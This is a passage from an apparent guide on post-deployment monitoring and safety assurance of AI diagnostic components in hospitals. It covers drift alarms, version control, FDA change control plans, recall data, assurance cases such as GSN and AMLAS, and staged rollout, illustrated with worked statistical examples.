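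Some apparent drift comes from a change in which patients the model is tested on. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUROC for a model that predicts death after surgery. Its developers had trained it on both inpatients and outpatients, but the live test covered only inpatients. Most outpatients are at low risk and easy to rank, so leaving them out could explain the fall without any change over time.

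Performance can also remain stable after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a diagnostic model for COVID-19 whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 for its first 19 weeks in use, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. This is weak reassurance, because 19 weeks is short and an AUROC of 0.70 is modest. The AUROC could also have stayed steady while the model's scores shifted enough to make the threshold wrong.

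Nobody has a reliable figure for how often diagnostic components drift. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and others that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but the combinations came from several fields, so 91% is not an estimate of the share of medical products that will degrade. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, and notes that few other reports of practical experience exist.

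### How long an alarm takes

Factories have long used *statistical process control*, which sets limits on normal variation and raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside them. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal by Feng and others to monitor medical AI in this way.

Suppose a hospital network confirms 50 cases of a disease each month, and its component has a sensitivity of 90%. The component misses five cases a month on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.1. A common choice is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the average. That threshold is 11.4 misses, so the alarm sounds in any month with 12 or more.

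If sensitivity falls to 80%, the expected number of misses doubles to 10 a month. But the alarm requires at least 12 misses in a month, which will happen in only about 29% of months, so it will take about 3.5 months on average to sound. By then the component will have missed about 17 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. There is about a one in eight chance that the alarm will not sound within six months.

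The network can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms or by pooling several months.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Chance of detecting the fall within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 misses in a month | 26 years | 64% |
| 10 misses in a month | 3.4 years | 91% |
| 27 misses in a quarter | 130 years | 76%, if the fall starts with the quarter |

If investigating an alarm takes a few days of staff time, one false alarm every 3.4 years is worth accepting to find the fall sooner. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and for a stop. The network could investigate at 10 misses and suspend the component at 12.

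Hospitals should decide before launching a device who has the authority to take it offline, according to Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). The hospital should also decide who may switch the device back on and what staff will use in the meantime.

A small hospital needs to pool its data with other hospitals using the same version of the AI, because its own cases accumulate too slowly. An emergency department that sees 100 cases a year needs six months to collect 50, so an alarm set at 12 misses would take about 21 months on average to go off.

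### Late and missing diagnoses

The 50 confirmed cases must include patients whom the component did not flag, and those patients may be diagnosed late or never. Interval cancers, for instance, can take two years to appear. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback from users, occasional audits or incident reports.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI has reported as normal without a radiologist. This can reveal a large fall in sensitivity but not a moderate one. Suppose the 50 monthly cases are among 5,000 patients, and the component leaves 4,500 unflagged. It would miss five cases at 90% sensitivity and ten at 80%. Radiologists who read a random tenth of the unflagged X-rays would find, on average, half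 a missed case a month at 90% and one at 80%, which is too small a difference to notice. If sensitivity fell to 10%, they would find four or five.

Other signals are available the same day because they do not require a confirmed diagnosis. They include the share of cases flagged, the average score, the number of missing inputs and the response time. In the same example, the component flags 500 patients a month, and that number typically varies by about 21 by chance. If a new scanner raised it to 600, the builder would see the change within a month. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would remove only five flags, too few to distinguish from chance. A builder therefore needs the quick signals to catch sudden faults and the confirmed diagnoses to catch a slow loss of sensitivity.

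*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after launch in 2024, but most of those hospitals had no continuous drift detection.

### When an alert changes the outcome

A useful alert can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients a month may deteriorate, and 30 of them would deteriorate if staff did nothing. Staff respond to the warnings and prevent 15 of those deteriorations. Only 15 of the 100 alerts are then followed by a recorded deterioration, so the model's positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 30% to 15%, although the model is as accurate as before. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, it may learn to give such patients lower scores, and staff would then stop receiving the warnings that had helped them prevent deteriorations.

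The bias can also go the other way, as when the sepsis alerts may have prompted the orders that defined a case. To recognise either effect, the builder should record what staff did after each alert and when. Hiding a random share of alerts would give a cleaner measurement, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help patients. The problem is smaller when the reference standard is a tissue examination, because an alert does not change whether the tissue is cancerous.

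### Pinning, testing and reversing an update

A builder *pins* a version by sending every case to one named version of the model until choosing to switch. With a general-purpose model on a vendor's servers, pinning works only until the vendor withdraws that version, so the contract should require enough notice to repeat the tests. Thirty days would not be enough for an emergency department that needs seven months to collect 60 new cases.

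The builder can save time by keeping the inputs and confirmed diagnoses from earlier tests and running both the old and new versions on them. Suppose 300 of these cases are diseased, and the new version catches 20 that the old one missed but misses 12 that the old one caught. The new version catches eight more overall, but if the two were equally sensitive, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Someone should also examine the 12 new misses. If most came from one scanner, the update could harm patients scanned on it even if it improved average sensitivity.

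A *rollback*, which returns the system to the previous version, works only if that version can still run and the builder has kept its threshold and surrounding software. The builder should also store the version number with every result, so that after a faulty update staff can find the patients affected and decide whose scans need another reading. *From model failure to system harm* points out that the public records often don't link software versions to the problems reported after release.

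### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a device. In 2022 Congress authorised an exception, the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

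A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn on its own, serve a new purpose or run on any replacement model. A manufacturer whose device depends on another company's language model therefore cannot assume that its plan covers the next version of that model.

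*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same limits for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data were not used in the retraining. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in subgroups of patients. A builder could ask any vendor for the same tests, even one without such a plan.

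Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. For about a quarter of the 43, the manufacturer did not publicly report how it would notify users of a change. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 70% of the notification plans used revised labels or instructions, and only 30% used direct correspondence. Staff who do not reread the instructions could easily miss a change, so a hospital's contract should require direct notice to a named person.

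The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined it in advance. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the EU may also add change control plans to its device law, but they would cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when applying.

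### What recalls show

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a product that violates FDA rules, often by updating its software. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and delays or loss of function for another 44.

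Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of clearance. Only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and some had many. Lee and colleagues note that the 43% is about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The age of the products may explain part of that difference. A device cleared in 2024 was less than a year old at the time of the study, so any recall it had counts as early.

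Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Neither association is proof that the factor causes recalls. A CT scanner with built-in AI has more parts that can fail than a standalone program, and its maker may not have reported a clinical study of the AI. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, but not for whether the AI was part of a larger machine. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints.

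In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The estimated rate of recall at any given time (the hazard) was 1.39 times as high for devices with missing information about clinical studies as for devices with published studies. But the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no association. The study's conclusion that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall is stronger than this result supports.

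The recorded causes can still help a builder decide what to test. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, attribute half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software and find that software changes also contribute substantially. These categories come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations.

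A clean recall record is weak evidence of accuracy. A component could miss twice as many cancers as its vendor claims and never be recalled if no one counts the misses. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so their figures may omit serious errors that a vendor corrected in an update.

### Incident reports and error rates

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a public database called MAUDE. Reuters searched it for products on the FDA's list of AI devices and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, carried by Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

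These counts cannot give an error rate. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own. Many errors go unreported, and the database does not record how often people used each device. Suppose one product has 20 reports from a million patients and another has five from 10,000. The second has fewer reports but 25 times as many per patient. Even that comparison would mislead if the second product's users reported every fault and the first's reported only one in a hundred.

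Gradual drift may leave no trace. *AEGIS* explains that a slow decline in performance is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database cannot capture it. A radiologist who finds one missed bleed cannot tell whether it is one of the misses the hospital expected or a sign that sensitivity has fallen.

On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service dating from 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. Its staff investigate each report and share the findings with the person who submitted it. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality or safety, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents,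 so they do not measure how often AI outputs were wrong.

### Two disputed records

Reuters' main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi does not diagnose, but its record shows how hard it is to attribute harm to one component. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients had strokes after an injury to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

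Integra LifeSciences, which bought TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and any injury.

Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, which justifies an investigation. But Reuters does not give the number of operations before and after the change, and publicity may have encouraged people to report. The maker described the AI as identifying anatomy and plotting a path between two points, while most of the injury reports allege errors in the displayed position of the instruments. An investigator would need the system's logs to establish which part failed, if any did.

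Medtronic's implanted heart monitors use AI to reduce false alerts. At least 16 reports claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16, found that the device had missed only one rhythm, and found no harm to patients. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, but did not fully explain each case to Reuters. These reports could therefore include anywhere from one to 16 actual misses, and patients may have had others that nobody noticed. A builder can avoid this uncertainty in its own system by saving the input, output, version and screen display for every case.

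### Can monitoring replace some testing before release?

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring. The best argument for this is that some failures appear only in use. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports the FDA's observation that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. For example, a larger test before release would not reveal the effect of a scanner that the hospital buys two years later.

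But this is an argument for adding monitoring, not for accepting a smaller test. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) calls validation before release "still necessary" though not sufficient. Even with 50 confirmed cases a month, an alarm can take months to go off after the miss rate doubles, and patients can be harmed by the errors in the meantime.

The national systems for catching such errors are also incomplete. ECRI announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had hired it to monitor AI devices in use. The project will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, but it will still be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. When Lee and colleagues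 finished their study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved.

RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that manufacturers argued existing rules are enough, pointing to the quality systems they must already run, which include handling complaints and collecting feedback. Those systems work for crashes and visibly absurd results, but customers cannot report a missed diagnosis that nobody has noticed.

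Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would give the manufacturer a reason to finish collecting the data, whereas a manufacturer that only promises to monitor may face no consequence if it never delivers the results.

The exchange is easiest to defend when the correct diagnosis is known quickly and someone can still correct the error. This is the case for AI that only changes the order in which brain scans are read, if a radiologist reads every scan within hours. Neither condition holds when AI clears mammograms without a radiologist, and it may have cleared tens of thousands more women by the time the missed cancers appear.

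## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

After testing, a builder has different kinds of evidence, such as a miss rate from stored scans, a contract with the vendor and notes from a rehearsed outage. An *assurance case*, which engineers often call a safety case, combines this evidence in a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and lists what is still unknown.

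For example, a hospital wants to buy a component that flags bleeding on head CT scans. Like the emergency department in the earlier examples, the hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, of whom 100 have the condition. A flag alerts the radiologist on duty, who reads that scan at once. Radiologists read all other scans within an hour. Under the error limits calculated earlier, the component may miss at most 5% of bleeds, provided that radiologists catch at least 80% of its misses in time. It may also raise at most 500 false alarms a year.

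### Writing down the argument

The hospital's top-level claim is that version 4.2 of the component, at a threshold of 0.6, is safe enough to prioritise the head CTs of adult emergency patients, as long as a radiologist reads every scan within an hour. The claim does not cover leaving unflagged scans until morning.

Five narrower claims support the top claim:

- The component analyses the right patients' scans.
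- Its errors stay within the limits.
- Patients are safe when it fails.
- Radiologists catch enough of its misses.
- Nobody can change it without a new test.

The hospital also writes down its assumptions and the known gaps in its testing. For example, it assumes that about 1% of scans will continue to show a bleed, and its tests included only six patients with bleeding around a brain tumour.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents such an argument as a diagram. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), rectangles contain claims, circles refer to evidence, and parallelograms explain how a group of claims supports the one above it. Ovals hold assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. The working group warns that using the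 notation does not make an argument true. Someone could draw a line from the claim "errors stay within the limits" to a report of a high AUROC, even though AUROC does not measure the error rates at the hospital's threshold.

### AMLAS and medical risk management

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages. The last column of the table applies these stages to the hospital's purchase.

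| Stage | What the builder has to establish | Who has the evidence for the CT component |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the whole system needs from the component to be safe | The hospital |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits that express those needs, including under difficult conditions | The hospital |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough | The vendor for training data, the hospital for its own test scans |
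| 4. Learning | That the type of model and the training method suit the requirements | The vendor |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets the limits on data kept separate from development | Both |
| 6. Deployment | That it still meets them once installed, and that someone checks the assumptions during use | The hospital |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the first two stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs. They start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider how many video frames show each sign and how far the car needs to stop. From this they derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They then convert this and two other requirements, on false detections and on the sign's position, into a minimum score of 0.90 on a single measure. A good result on false detections could raise a combined score enough to hide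 too many misses, so they also require evidence that a model with that score meets each original requirement. The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping separate limits for misses and false alarms.

The full process is demanding. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. A hospital that buys a finished component cannot produce the evidence about training itself, so it has to get that evidence from the vendor or record it as missing.

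ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, reduces the risks that are too high, and keeps checking after release. AMLAS fits inside this process. The hazard analysis supplies the safety requirements for stage 1, and the test results from the later stages are evidence that the risk controls work. In June 2026, ISO published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026). According to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, it covers risks including those from training data, bias, drift and retraining.

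The ISO guidance excludes devices that use language models or other generative AI, and AMLAS was designed mainly for models trained on labelled examples. Builders who use a language model can keep the structure of claims and evidence but must design more of their own tests. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Component Testing* that tests of AI agents, which plan and use tools over many steps, have to cover the whole sequence of steps because failures often come from how the parts work together.

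### A real case from an English hospital

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) covers Paige Prostate, software that a hospital had bought. The software marks suspected cancer on images of biopsy tissue and grades it. A team of clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers went through each step of the hospital's workflow and asked what would happen if the output were missing, unrequested, late or wrong. They identified eight hazards, including a missed cancer, a marker on the wrong spot and a disputed grade.

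Their work shows why a hospital needs its own analysis even when the vendor has done one. To keep patients' identities from the software, this hospital removed them before sending the images and matched the results to patients afterwards. That created a new risk of matching a result to the wrong patient, which the team countered with a unique link for each patient. In an earlier study, the software correctly reported cancer but put its marker on benign tissue, and a pathologist then changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign. The hospital's version also shows a map of all suspicious areas, which makes that mistake less likely.

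Many of the other controls are training and instructions that tell pathologists to make the final decision themselves. ISO 14971 ranks information and training below safer design and built-in protection, and the experiments on clinicians support that ranking.

### The builder's verification list

The hospital writes the following list before it sees any results. All five claims have to pass, because each covers a different way patients could be harmed. For example, having radiologists who are excellent at catching the model's misses does not make up for a vendor being able to replace the model overnight.

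| Claim | Acceptance criterion | Evidence that can support it | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right patients | At least 99% of eligible scans get a result; none of 59 unsuitable scans sent on purpose does | Vendor's list of tested patients and scanners; silent trial; stress test with children's scans and other body parts | An unsuitable scan gets a result, or no test included a group that the hospital often treats |
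| Error within limits | At most 4 misses in 181 bleeds; at most 500 false alarms a year | Stored scans from after the model's training; silent trial on live scans | A fifth miss, or more false alarms than staff can handle |
| Safe fallback | In rehearsed outages, staff notice within 15 minutes and no scan waits more than an hour | Rehearsals by day and by night; regular test scans | Staff mistake "not analysed" for "not flagged", or a scan waits too long |
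| Useful human review | Radiologists catch at least 72 of 82 bleeds that the component missed | Reader study with the component's output on the screen; reading times from the silent trial | They catch fewer than 72, or read too many scans late |
| Controlled updates | The vendor cannot change the model without the hospital's agreement; staff can restore the old version within an hour | Contract; version number stored with every result; rehearsed rollback | The vendor reserves the right to change the model without notice |

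The numbers for misses and for human review come from the exact binomial calculation used earlier. With these numbers, a component that misses exactly 5% of bleeds has less than a 5% chance of passing, as do radiologists who catch only 80% of the component's misses.

The hospital can find 181 bleeds in about two years of stored scans, but not 82 misses, because an acceptable component would miss at most about nine of those bleeds. It has to get scans with missed bleeds from the vendor or from other hospitals that use the same version. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that methods such as AMLAS do not fully address how clinicians and AI work together, so human review needs its own row.

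Software can enforce part of the last row by blocking any new version that fails its tests. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms and found that many studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use. The hospital should therefore try to install a version it knows is faulty and check that the software blocks it.

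### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the component has an AUROC of 0.96 and misses four of the 181 bleeds, so it passes the test for misses. In the silent trial, however, it flags 12% of the scans that show no bleed. That would be 1,188 false alarms a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take 297 hours, and the department can spare only 125. The high AUROC does not help, because staff have to work with one threshold. Raising the threshold until the component flags only 5% of scans without a bleed would make it miss 14 of the 181 bleeds, or 7.7%, which is over the limit for misses.

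The hospital can test more, narrow the use, add a safeguard or decline to deploy the component. More testing would be pointless here because seven months of live scans have already established the false alarm rate to within about one percentage point, and that rate is more than twice the limit.

Narrowing the use may work if the false alarms are concentrated in one group. Suppose 700 of the 1,188 come from patients who have had brain surgery. If the hospital excludes these patients and reads their scans as it did before, 488 false alarms remain, just within the limit. But it chose this exclusion after seeing the results, so it needs to test the narrower use on new patients. If a tenth of bleeds occur in the excluded group, the hospital would see 90 eligible bleeds a year, and collecting 181 would take two years. Four similar hospitals testing together could collect them in about six months.

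A safeguard could instead reduce the harm from each false alarm. The component could move a scan to the top of the queue without calling the radiologist. If each false alarm then took only five minutes, 1,188 of them would take 99 hours. Patients with a bleed might wait longer, so the hospital would have to measure the delay and recalculate the limit for misses. If neither change works, the hospital should decline to deploy the component.

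The vendor's results can also conflict with the hospital's. Suppose the vendor reports a miss rate of 3%, but the component misses six of the 60 bleeds in the silent trial. If the true rate at the hospital were 3%, six or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital should rely on its own result unless a check of the six scans reveals wrong labels. If most of the misses came from one scanner, the hospital could exclude that scanner and test again.

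When a vendor withholds information, the decision to deploy depends on whether the hospital's own tests can make up for it. If the vendor will not say which hospitals supplied its training data, that data might include this hospital's stored scans, and the component would then do better on them than on new patients. The hospital can avoid this problem by testing only on scans taken after the vendor finished training the model. If the vendor will not share results for older patients, the hospital can test the component on scans from its own older patients.

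Testing the current version of a model cannot show how later versions will perform, so a hospital also needs a commitment from the vendor about updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that when another company maintains and can update the model, the system's owner can no longer assume that the tested configuration will stay the same. If the vendor refuses to keep the version fixed or announce changes, the hospital should not deploy the model, however good its current results are.

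### Practice in aviation and machine monitoring

Aviation regulators also want a statement of how the system will be used and a traceable path from hazards to tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning applications by how much authority people keep. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, which covered level 1, where the AI only assists a person. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to level 2, where people and AI work as a team. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI.

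In 2019, the standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe began joint work on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. They planned for the first edition to cover models trained on labelled examples before use. A supplier that claims to follow the standard should name the draft or edition it used.

EASA's guidance assumes that the model stops learning before approval, so the tested model is the one used in flight. A hospital can impose the same condition by keeping the version it tested. Aviation regulators put more weight than hospitals do on how developers chose the data and trained the model, partly because tests alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires. A hospital usually knows less about the training but can compare the model's output with diagnoses from thousands of its own patients.

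A diagnostic system also depends on the people who interpret its findings, as a helicopter accident shows. On 1 April 2009 the main gearbox of a Super Puma broke up over the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 2011 that a cracked gear had caused the failure. A week before the crash, a magnetic detector had picked up a metal particle from the gearbox, but staff did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was failing. The detection methods gave no further warning. Magnets elsewhere in the gearbox had made debris less likely to reach the detector.

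The detector used no AI, but the case closely matches the verification list. The sensor correctly raised a flag, but the human review failed, and another part of the machine made the sensor less likely to detect later debris. Testing the detector alone would have revealed neither problem. Unlike hospitals, engineers can take a gearbox apart to find out whether a flag was right. They can also run damaged gears on a test rig to collect enough examples of faults, although artificial damage may look different from a natural crack.

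### Can an assurance case be more than paperwork?

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from an accident inquiry. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

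Nancy Leveson objected more generally, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. A hospital is especially prone to this bias if it signs the contract and announces the launch before anyone starts writing the safety case. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which applies AMLAS to an AI that recommends sepsis treatment, also argues against adding safety assurance at the end.

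Defenders reply that a good case has to record doubts and answer them. The 2021 version of GSN has symbols for this. A reviewer can use a dashed arrow to attach contrary evidence to any claim, and if the challenge succeeds, a cross through the claim marks it as defeated.

Suppose a reviewer at the hospital points out that the 181 bleeds came from radiologists' reports, so the test left out any bleed the radiologists had missed. The team has a second radiologist re-read 300 scans reported as normal and finds no bleeds. By the rule of three, up to 1% of such scans could still show a bleed. Among 9,900 scans a year, that is up to 99 unnoticed bleeds, about as many as the hospital knows of. Lowering this bound to ten a year would take about 3,000 re-readings, or 250 hours at five minutes each. The team could instead search the records for patients who returned with a bleed within a month, which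 would take less work but miss those who went elsewhere. Until the team has done one of these, the possibility of missed bleeds belongs in the list of known gaps.

The symbols are useful only if someone raises the doubts. The reviewer should therefore be independent of the vendor and of the manager who wants the product, and should have the authority to stop the launch. Writing down in advance which results would stop the launch also makes it harder to explain away a failure.

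By this standard, the prostate case has two strengths. It includes published examples of the software's errors in the hospital, and it identifies a risk that the hospital itself had introduced. But it rates all eight hazards as acceptable without further controls, and two of its seven authors worked for the vendor. It also rates the probability of a missed cancer as "low", which it defines only in words such as "unlikely" and "rare", so nobody can say how many misses would prove the rating wrong.

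A case can also become outdated. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite research that found maintaining safety cases to be largely manual, costly and prone to error. They propose linking each claim to monitoring data, so that software reopens the claim when an assumption fails. So far they have built only the pre-release part and demonstrated it on an example robot that inspects nuclear stores. The hospital can do the same by hand if it records which claim each monitoring alarm would reopen and who has to respond.

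### Releasing the system in stages

A builder can limit the harm from a wrong decision by starting with close supervision and loosening it as evidence accumulates. Suppose an AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then reviews only a weekly sample.

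If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 it is about 0.6%. These bounds are reasonable for treatments that rarely do serious harm, but the review could easily miss a rare danger. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, the physician would have a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. The later samples add evidence slowly. At 20 prescriptions a week, for example, reviewing another 300 would take 15 weeks.

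The bounds also assume that the physician recognises every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept a plausible mistake, and a physician who has only the information given to the AI cannot notice what the AI failed to ask. Following up the patients would reveal some of these errors.

The English prostate study used a stricter first stage, in which pathologists completed and locked their own report before they saw the AI's output. In a later phase, they read with the AI from the start. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues report that seeing the AI's output led pathologists to change the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and that five of the changes could have affected treatment. This design measures what the AI adds to the pathologist's own reading. Because researchers examined only the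 disagreements, they could not detect a cancer that both the pathologist and the AI missed.

For the CT component, the hospital should count bleeds, not patients, when deciding whether to loosen supervision. At 1% prevalence, the first 500 patients would include only about five bleeds, and a component that misses one bleed in five would still have a 33% chance of catching all five. The hospital could begin by having radiologists record their own reading of every scan before they see whether the component flagged it. It could end this stage after 59 bleeds with no misses, or 93 with one miss, which would take between seven months and a year. The plan should also specify which results would lead the hospital to return to closer supervision.
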